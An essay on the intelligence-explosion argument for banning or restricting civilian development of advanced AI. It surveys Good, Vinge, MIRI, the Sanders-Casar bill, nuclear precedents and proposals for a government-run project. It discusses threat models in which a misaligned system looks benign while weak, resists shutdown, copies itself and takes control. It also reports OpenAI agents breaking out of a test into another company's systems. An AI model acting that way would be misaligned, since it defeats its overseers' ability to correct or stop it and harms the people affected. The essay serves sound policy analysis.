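# The intelligence explosion argument for barring civilian development of advanced AI

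## The argument and its terms

The intelligence explosion argument holds that companies, universities and private individuals should not be free to build the most advanced AI. It starts from the possibility that AI systems could do AI research well enough to build better systems, which would then build better ones. If that loop runs fast, AI might become too capable for anyone to control within months. It might also give people new or cheaper means of mass killing. Proponents conclude that private developers should not be free to start this process, but they disagree about who, if anyone, should be.

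### Good's machine

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more likely than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

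Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, remarks that people who quote the passage usually drop this condition, as the philosopher David Chalmers does in *The Singularity* (2010). Good had also claimed, in his opening sentence, that human survival depends on building the machine. Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, then 82, suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

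In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, followed by a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He thought confining such a system would fail because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually find helpful-sounding advice that set it free. He also thought a ban would fail because the competitive advantage was so great that outlawing the technology "merely assures that someone else" develops it first.

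Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "recursive self-improvement" in 2001. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described an institute whose whole purpose was to prevent a catastrophe from Good's intelligence explosion. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought these worries to general readers. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

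### Training, compute and weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called model weights. These are set by training rather than by hand. The weights start at random values, the network guesses the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and each weight is shifted slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. Further training, called post-training, teaches the network to follow instructions and solve problems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that in mathematics and coding, models now generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed.

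All this takes compute, meaning the hardware and the operations it performs. Training runs are usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The largest runs of 2025 probably took more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that international assessment. A person doing one operation a second would need about three billion billion years to do what the chips do in a few months.

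The finished model is a file of weights, and whoever holds the file can copy, run and alter it. A developer who releases an open-weight model, which anybody can download, therefore cannot take it back. Running a single copy needs far less hardware than training did, so a company with enough chips to train a leading model can then run a great many copies of it. This capacity is what makes the loop powerful. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

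*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) divides AI progress, as it stood in early 2025, into three streams. Raw compute in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Post-training was adding a further factor of three a year, according to an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic. Together, these had the same effect as increasing training compute more than thirtyfold a year. Only the growth in raw compute depends on more hardware. The rest comes from ideas and code, which copies of an AI system can work on directly by writing training software, proposing and running experiments, making up practice problems for the next model, and looking for algorithms that need less compute. AI already writes most of the code at the companies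 that build it, though how much this speeds up their research is a separate question.

### What could drive an explosion

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, whether humans do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the gains accelerate or die out. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, which Chan and colleagues define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

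A software intelligence explosion could happen on existing chips. Better algorithms, data and code would let those chips do more, and developers could use each improved system for further research almost immediately.

Faster chips offer another route to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers quotes an early version of this argument from Yudkowsky. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are AI systems running on those same processors. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the fourth takes three months. In theory, processor speed would grow without limit within four years. In practice, producing new chips involves manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, which is one reason Chan and colleagues think the software route deserves more attention in the near term.

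The broadest version includes the whole industrial base. AI-directed robots would build chip plants, power stations and more robots, so the stock of hardware would grow faster and faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion and think rapid AI-driven research would probably lead to it.

The route to an intelligence explosion matters a good deal to anyone who wants to restrict it. Factories are hard to hide, but a software explosion could happen in existing data centres, with systems the developer has never released, and Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders might not see it.

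### The premises

The argument for barring civilian development (development by anyone other than a government or an intergovernmental project) needs other premises besides an intelligence explosion. Its steps are as follows.

1. AI systems can come to do the research that produces better AI systems.
2. The resulting feedback makes AI capability rise very fast.
3. Capability then outruns people's ability to control it.
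4. The same capability makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, or makes new ones possible.
5. Ordinary company law and regulation cannot contain harms of this kind.
6. So civilians should not be free to build these systems.

Chalmers had earlier set out the technical part as separate premises, that there will be AI at human level, then AI beyond any human, then AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He qualified every step with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Chalmers therefore did not predict that an explosion would happen whatever people do. Those who argue for barring civilian development recommend one of his defeaters, active prevention.

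The steps of the argument do not all follow from one another. Runaway feedback requires AI that can do AI research, but AI could do a great deal of research without causing it if each further improvement took enough extra effort. Whether feedback would run away therefore depends on the rate of return on research effort.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. It could come after slow progress in AI as well as after a runaway. Shulman and Armstrong, who compared a race for advanced AI with the race for the atomic bomb, give the usual reason for expecting it. More resources and a good defence against attack help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal could look benevolent while it is weak and under test, then do great harm once it is strong, even if nobody intended that harm. They point out that developing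 advanced AI is itself dangerous, whereas nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly when used. The nearest precedent they find is the worry among Manhattan Project scientists that a test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Informal calculations at the time made that look extremely improbable, but a more formal check came only after the tests.

The danger from weapons is separate from the intelligence explosion and from loss of control. A model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen would be dangerous even if AI progress stopped the next day. The danger would come from the model doing what its user asked, so perfect obedience, which would prevent loss of control, would not prevent this harm. Someone who expects no explosion can therefore still accept a ban on civilian development because of the weapons premise, and a critic who refutes the explosion weakens the argument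 but does not defeat it.

An explosion takes away the time to respond, which makes both dangers worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Defences would not all speed up together. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture each dose of vaccine and give it to a patient. On control, Ord notes that bigger jumps between models would deprive society of the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful ones, and that a single misaligned system, one pursuing something other than what its developers intended, could deliberately corrupt every system after it. Chan and colleagues allow that AI might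 also speed up safety research, so the argument holds only if the acceleration adds more to the dangers than to the remedies.

The premise about law gets less attention than the others, and it depends heavily on the word "ordinary". Company law works largely by making firms pay damages after they cause harm. That deters a firm that expects to survive the harm and could afford the damages, but a firm may not meet either condition if the harm is a pandemic or the end of human control. To step in earlier, regulators need to know what companies are doing, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover the internal use of AI for research inadequately or do not specify what companies should report. Competition also encourages risk-taking. Shulman and Armstrong describe a race between states in which everyone bears the risk while the winner gets the benefits of winning,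 and companies face the same temptation. This is decent evidence that today's rules fall short, but much weaker evidence that no rules for private developers could work. Chan and colleagues themselves respond by proposing better rules.

The conclusion also does not follow from the last premise alone. Even if ordinary law fails, a bar is justified only if it would work and would prevent more harm than it causes. Vinge denied that it would work. It could also cause great harm by delaying medical cures, which the same acceleration might bring forward by years or decades.

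### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

The standard definition of weapons of mass destruction comes from the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments, which wrote it in August 1948 to specify which weapons lay outside its remit. *New Types and Systems of WMD* (Zaleski, 2011) quotes the list: atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the others on the list. A new weapon therefore counts if it is destructive enough, however it works. A cyberattack that killed on the scale of an atomic bomb would arguably qualify, but emptying bank accounts would not be enough.

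The clause on future weapons has already caused one long dispute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union sought a general ban on new types of such weapons while they were still being researched, and suggested infrasound and genetic weapons as candidates. Western states objected to banning weapons that nobody could specify, and wanted separate agreements, each with a definite scope and a way to verify compliance. The same objection applies to the argument about AI wherever it relies on weapons that do not exist yet, because the restrictions would come before anyone could say what the weapon is.

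### Three readings of the conclusion

"Civilians should not be free to build these systems" can mean that nobody may build them, that only governments may, or that companies may do so only under licence. These readings depend on different premises.

If the main fear is loss of control, the ban most naturally applies to everyone, because advanced AI that no one can control is no safer in a ministry than in a company. If the main fear is weapons in the wrong hands, reserving the work to governments makes more sense, since some states already keep nuclear arsenals that no private citizen may own. But this reading assumes that governments can control what they build, so a supporter cannot rely too heavily on the premise about control. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) find the same division among experts. Those who expect the first builder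 of superintelligence to dominate everyone else assume that the builder will stay in charge of it, and those who expect human extinction assume the opposite. A government monopoly also raises the danger of permanent totalitarianism, which Shulman and Armstrong mention but the premises leave out.

Licensing fits the modest version of the premise about law, which says that present rules are inadequate but legislators could fix them. A licence could cover the development process as well as the finished system. Ord lists limits on how fast capability can grow each month, compulsory pauses at set capability levels, and bans on particular methods of self-improvement.

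People who have considered the argument mostly take one of four positions. Some want to prohibit everyone, including governments, from developing advanced AI because they do not believe anyone can yet control it. Others would let only governments develop it because they think technology with such military importance belongs with the state. A third group would leave development to private companies under public supervision and require them to report, submit to outside checks and stop when told to. A fourth group rejects the premises, expecting AI to advance more slowly or matter less than the argument requires, and sees no reason for special restrictions on who may build it.

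## The case for prohibiting these systems for everyone

People who want a universal ban would stop both governments and companies from building superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has made a detailed case for such a ban, and the campaign group ControlAI lobbies for one. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, says he wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, came to the same view after a career spent largely on nuclear weapons and disarmament.

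In October 2025 Browne joined the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 800 other prominent people, in signing the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a separate US bill, quotes both conditions.

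An open letter in 2023 asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The 2025 statement sets no time limit and would keep its ban until there is a scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and the public supports building it. Public support would still be required if scientists solved the control problem, because superintelligence would change everyone's life and the signatories think the public should have a say in whether that happens. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or how much public support is enough.

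### Why the builder makes no difference

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI progress will not stop at human level, that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. It also argues that building a system with the wrong goals would be lethal, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent it. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and techniques.

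MIRI cites the board game Go as evidence that human ability is no natural stopping point for AI. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI also notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that connecting more chips is sometimes enough to give an AI system ten times the computing power. The Go example is good evidence that AI won't naturally stop at human level, but weaker evidence about how fast it would pass that level in science or politics, because much of the world lacks the fixed rules and clear winner that let the program learn from unlimited practice against itself.

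A ministry that built superintelligence would use the same methods as a company, so MIRI thinks the result would be the same. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, say so in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want treaties that ban governments from building superintelligence too.

In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Browne expects superintelligent systems to be able to improve themselves, copy themselves and resist being shut down, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. A state can decide whether to use a warhead it owns, but it might not get to decide anything if it owned a superintelligence.

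A government could still be a safer builder than a company in some respects, since it has no shareholders and might be willing to go slowly. But it would face competition from rival states, and military secrecy would keep most outside scientists from checking its work. Supporters of a ban only have to show that neither can make the risk low enough, not that both are equally dangerous. If a careful state project could cut the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 1%, the case for banning both would be much weaker. This part of the argument therefore depends much more on how little anyone knows about controlling such systems than on what governments are like.

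Browne concludes that all governments should be able to agree on a ban, because no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. He proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. But leaders will accept this reasoning only if they believe that nobody can control the technology. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump, who uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

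### Failure without a second attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the part that failed and the manufacturer changes the design. This method requires that people can still investigate and correct the design after a failure, which they could not do if a superintelligent system took control from them.

Browne, too, recalls the Manhattan Project scientists' fear in 1945 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations suggested that it would not, but Browne says leading AI scientists now report that they see no technical way to control a more intelligent system. He adds that the world has avoided nuclear war since then partly by luck, even though humans have controlled the weapons throughout.

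Weaker systems fail in survivable ways, and people can learn from those failures. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. But those lessons are hard to apply to stronger systems. Shulman and Armstrong warned that a system with the wrong goals can look benevolent while it is weak. If so, good behaviour in weak systems is little evidence that strong ones will behave well. At some point developers have to rely for the first time on a system strong enough to take over.

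Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about the period just after the first fully capable system exists. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the system itself under constrained conditions and use its abilities to help them. He guesses that the fastest progress would last weeks to months, followed by about a year of slower but still rapid gains. This would work only if the system stayed contained and gave honest help while researchers were still finding out whether it was safe. Supporters of a ban think neither assumption is justified. This is probably the main technical disagreement between those who want a long prohibition and those who want a short pause near the end of development.

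Some critics fear that a ban would give governments too much power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already ban chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. Cutting-edge AI needs an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could watch data centres and leave ordinary people alone. MIRI has drafted a treaty along these lines. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if chips and algorithms keep improving, a laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years, so they propose preventing those improvements. This makes their reply less reassuring, because stopping research on algorithms means controlling what scientists may work on and publish, which is more intrusive than counting chips in large buildings.

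### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have put much of this position into a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The full text is public as Senate bill 5493. Congress has not passed it, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass while Republicans hold the majority. Some current employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

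The sponsors argue that AI companies have admitted they are losing control and that they cannot be left to police themselves. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office lists past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their safeguards could not keep up with their systems, and accuses all three of racing ahead anyway. Casar calls cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck".

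The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it defines superintelligence as any system that outperforms people at most kinds of thinking, or any system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

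A second ban covers any system with at least one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six, including a system's capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

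A pause would also begin at once for systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is less than a tenth of what the largest training runs of 2025 probably used. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before any public release.

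The department would monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built. It would work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar liken these penalties to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

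Their summary extends the prohibition to every "person or entity". US courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, so a ban meant to bind the Pentagon as well as Google has to make that clear.

### Whether the bill would ban today's AI

The libertarian magazine Reason objects that the bill's definitions cover systems already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first precursor trait, the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. It also quotes a press release in which the bill's sponsors claim that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Together, these statements mean that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems. The ban covers developing, possessing,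 funding and deploying such a system, including deployment inside the company that made it, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

A defender could argue that a model which writes code for a human researcher does not automate "the process" of research, because that means automating all of it. But the clause also covers a system that "greatly" accelerates research, and nobody has said how much acceleration that requires. The trait of deceiving humans is no easier to apply, since current models can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one.

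Casar said in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, Roll Call reports, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. This does not answer the objection. The pause exempts systems below a compute threshold and ends when the department is ready, but the ban on precursor traits depends on what a system can do and has no such end date. Sponsors who want to halt today's frontier systems might accept that result, but they would then have to defend the bill as a ban on existing products. Some existing models might stay legal if their dangerous capabilities were removed under the new department's supervision, but that would be little use to a company whose model is valuable because it speeds up research.

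The AI researcher Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and can see a case for a pause of several years, but he opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) calls a permanent, unilateral ban too broad and expects it to leave the United States behind. He also thinks the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure AI against human ability. He was responding to the 3 September announcement. The later definition of superintelligence is narrower, but the ban is still permanent and would at first bind only the United States.

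Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers build more capable systems once they had shown a competent independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align, control and oversee them. This is close to the first condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, except that a regulator would decide instead of a scientific consensus, and it drops the condition about public support. It also gives companies a reason to work on safety, since success would let them proceed, whereas under the bill they would need a new act of Congress.

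Casar has since proposed something narrower, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" in early November, the day after the evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna had announced a similar plan in September. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*.

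A narrow ban would target the feedback loop and leave most uses of AI alone, but it would still need to define what it prohibits. Asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which, as Reason notes, uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. If the term covers any AI help in building AI, as Ord uses it, a ban would stop ordinary work at every leading company, since AI already writes most of their code. If it covers only research without human involvement, a company could keep a few people involved and lose little speed.

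### What delay would cost

Advanced AI might cure diseases, so a ban could lead to deaths even if it also prevented a catastrophe. If a ten-year delay cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, it would save 400 million expected lives, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years. The delay would therefore lose more lives than it saved only if AI would have prevented more than two thirds of those deaths.

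The sum counts some people twice, because a few of the people killed by extinction would have died during the decade anyway. Correcting for this moves the threshold only slightly, to about 69%.

The result depends far more on the assumed risk. The table sets the expected lives saved against deaths from all causes.

| Extinction risk without delay | Risk after delay | Expected lives saved | Equivalent to all deaths over |
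|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 40 million | 8 months |
| 10% | 5% | 400 million | 6 years 8 months |
| 90% | 50% | 3.2 billion | 53 years |

If only people alive today count, someone who puts the risk near 1% should therefore resist almost any long delay, while someone close to MIRI's view should accept a delay of fifty years, even if AI would otherwise have abolished death. Hinton's estimates vary enough to change the answer. MIRI quotes him calling 10% over 20 years a reasonable number to give governments and, on another occasion, putting the risk above 50%.

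This calculation leaves out future generations. About 130 million babies are born each year, so another century would add about 13 billion people. Five percentage points of extinction risk amounts to an expected loss of 650 million of those lives, more than all the deaths in the decade of delay. Anyone who gives future people much weight will find delay easier to justify.

The case for prohibition also assumes that delay would reduce the risk. A ban in one country might hand the lead to a less careful builder elsewhere, which could raise the risk. Other dangers, such as war and pandemics, would continue during the delay, and a well-behaved superintelligence might have reduced them. A slow rollout of AI's medical benefits helps the case for waiting less than one might expect, because a ten-year delay would push the whole rollout back by ten years.

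Counting lives also ignores their length. Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, counts years of life in his 2026 paper and comes out far less cautious. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He gives people now alive an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching now beats never launching when

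(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. Most of that tolerance comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same inequality would put the limit at 33%.

Bostrom also considers a temporary delay instead of a permanent ban, and asks how long it is worth waiting for safety research to lower the risk. In most of his cases, the best delay is no more than a few years. It is longest when safety research advances at a moderate pace, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if progress is very slow. He favours developing a system quickly until it is ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

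One assumption in the model biases it against waiting. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before launch, to match the 40 remaining years. The actual rate is about 1 in 130, because most people alive are not yet old. In the earlier example, where ten years' delay cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, launching at once gives each person 1,260 expected years, using his figure of 1,400 years. Waiting gives about 1,045 on Bostrom's death rate but about 1,240 on the actual one, nearly as many as launching at once.

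In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set aside the perspective of minimising existential risk and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

In Bostrom's model, never launching superintelligence is the best choice when the initial risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the initial risk is extremely high. They seem less sure that safety research would barely reduce it, since Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

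## The case for reserving development to governments

Some people who would not trust a private company with superintelligence still want someone to build it, either for its benefits or because they expect a rival state to build it otherwise. They would give the work to one government or to several together. Companies could take part as contractors, as aircraft makers do when they build bombers, but governments would have the final say over what to build and who could use it. Supporters often begin with the example of atomic energy, which the United States reserved to the federal government in 1946 and partly opened to private firms eight years later.

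### The nuclear precedent

The first plan for controlling atomic energy was international. Early in 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked a board of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large federal power company, chaired the board, and its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published that March, the board rejected a treaty that merely outlawed atomic weapons. It also rejected a ban policed by inspectors, because inspecting nationally owned plants would breed suspicion and encourage deceit.

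The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run all dangerous atomic activities. It counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making that into a weapon. The authority would therefore own uranium mines, although a mine alone is a long way from a bomb. Governments and private firms could do the rest under licence, including medical research with radioactive tracers and running small research reactors.

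The consultants wanted safety to depend on physics, not on operators' intentions, so they called an activity safe if it could not contribute to a bomb, or at least not quickly. They counted some large power reactors as safe if the fuel contained an added material that made it unsuitable for weapons. Anyone who seized the fuel from such a reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs, which would give others time to respond. The consultants warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move, and it did. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, a material once widely thought useless for bombs.

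This plan would have barred both national governments and private firms from doing dangerous work. The consultants thought the chances of safeguarding the future were "hopeless" if nations or their citizens did that work. Their report is therefore a better precedent for an international AI project than for an American one.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties for violators that no country could veto. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs before settling the controls. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan in December, and it then stalled in the Security Council.

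The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on atomic energy. A new federal commission owned all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could make it. Private firms could work in those plants only as contractors, and information about weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it. A second act in 1954 let companies build and own power reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years and still has a monopoly on the weapons. The United States stopped being the only country with nuclear weapons in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed the design to Moscow while working on the Manhattan Project.

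### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Atomic energy, like AI, was both useful and dangerous for the same technical reasons, and the United States eventually let companies sell nuclear electricity without letting them own bombs. The dangerous work also required uranium and enrichment plants, which were scarce and hard to hide. Advanced chips and large data centres play roughly the same role in AI.

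In 1946, however, the US government already owned the atomic industry because it had built it. Companies built the AI industry with more than a trillion dollars of private money, so a government that wanted a monopoly would have to take over a working business with customers throughout the economy. A writer in Lawfare adds that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, the bomb, whereas a country that wants to lead in AI has to lead in many uses at once.

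Safe work is also harder to separate from dangerous work in AI than in nuclear energy. A reactor whose fuel has been made unusable for weapons can't produce a bomb, even if its operator is a spy. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds its weights can retrain it to comply. Theft of weights is also harder to notice than theft of plutonium, because the originals stay in place, and the thief can keep making copies, whereas stolen plutonium is only enough for a limited number of bombs.

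An intelligence explosion might also shorten the consultants' two or three years of warning to months or less. That would make a government monopoly harder to police, but it would also make leaving the weights with a company with ordinary commercial security more worrying.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence. He mainly forecast that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that a government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. He imagined something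 like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture that the leading companies would "voluntarily" join, and didn't think the state would need to seize them.

He thought superintelligence would at first be the most powerful military weapon, and that chief executives should not command it. The US government has a constitution, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these have restrained it for centuries. He wrote that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably meant OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days.

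Aschenbrenner also doubted that any company could keep its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. Good enough security would mean vetting researchers, monitoring them constantly and physically guarding the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) similarly warns that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", or infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party. If this is right, a company's safety precautions matter less than they seem to, because whoever steals the weights may not follow them.

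But a government can protect a project without owning it, as Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The US government could provide security for several companies, or set strict standards and leave the companies to pay for meeting them. A single project would have more money for security and fewer systems to defend, but it would also be a more tempting target. State secrecy is no guarantee either, since Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union while working under military guard at Los Alamos.

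Aschenbrenner's argument about safety depends more directly on the intelligence explosion. Competing companies might race through it, and even a careful company could not slow down for long while its rivals continued. A national project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to solve safety problems. He thought regulation might be adequate if AI developed slowly, but not in a year when the situation changed every week and officials had to decide from ambiguous evidence whether to delay the next training run. He admitted he wasn't confident a government project would handle this competently, but he thought start-ups would be worse.

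The government monopoly was meant to be temporary. Aschenbrenner expected private firms to develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the most dangerous period was over, much as Boeing used what it had learned from building the B-52 with the military to build the 707 airliner.

By December 2026 the US government was more involved, but the companies had not merged. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), they had made commitments in a White House accord, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chaired a government "SI Force". Some officials had held early talks about taking shares in AI companies. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, R Street Institute, 2026) mentions these talks and Senator Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of the large AI companies.

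Others want full public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into democratically controlled national laboratories if investors abandon them. These plans have different aims from Aschenbrenner's. A government that owns half of a company collects half of the profits, but it may have no more control over a dangerous training run than before. It also gains a financial reason to let the run continue.

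### An Intelsat for AGI

A national project would leave one government in charge of superintelligence. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, proposes an international project that the United States would lead but not fully control. The project would first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can, and eventually superintelligence.

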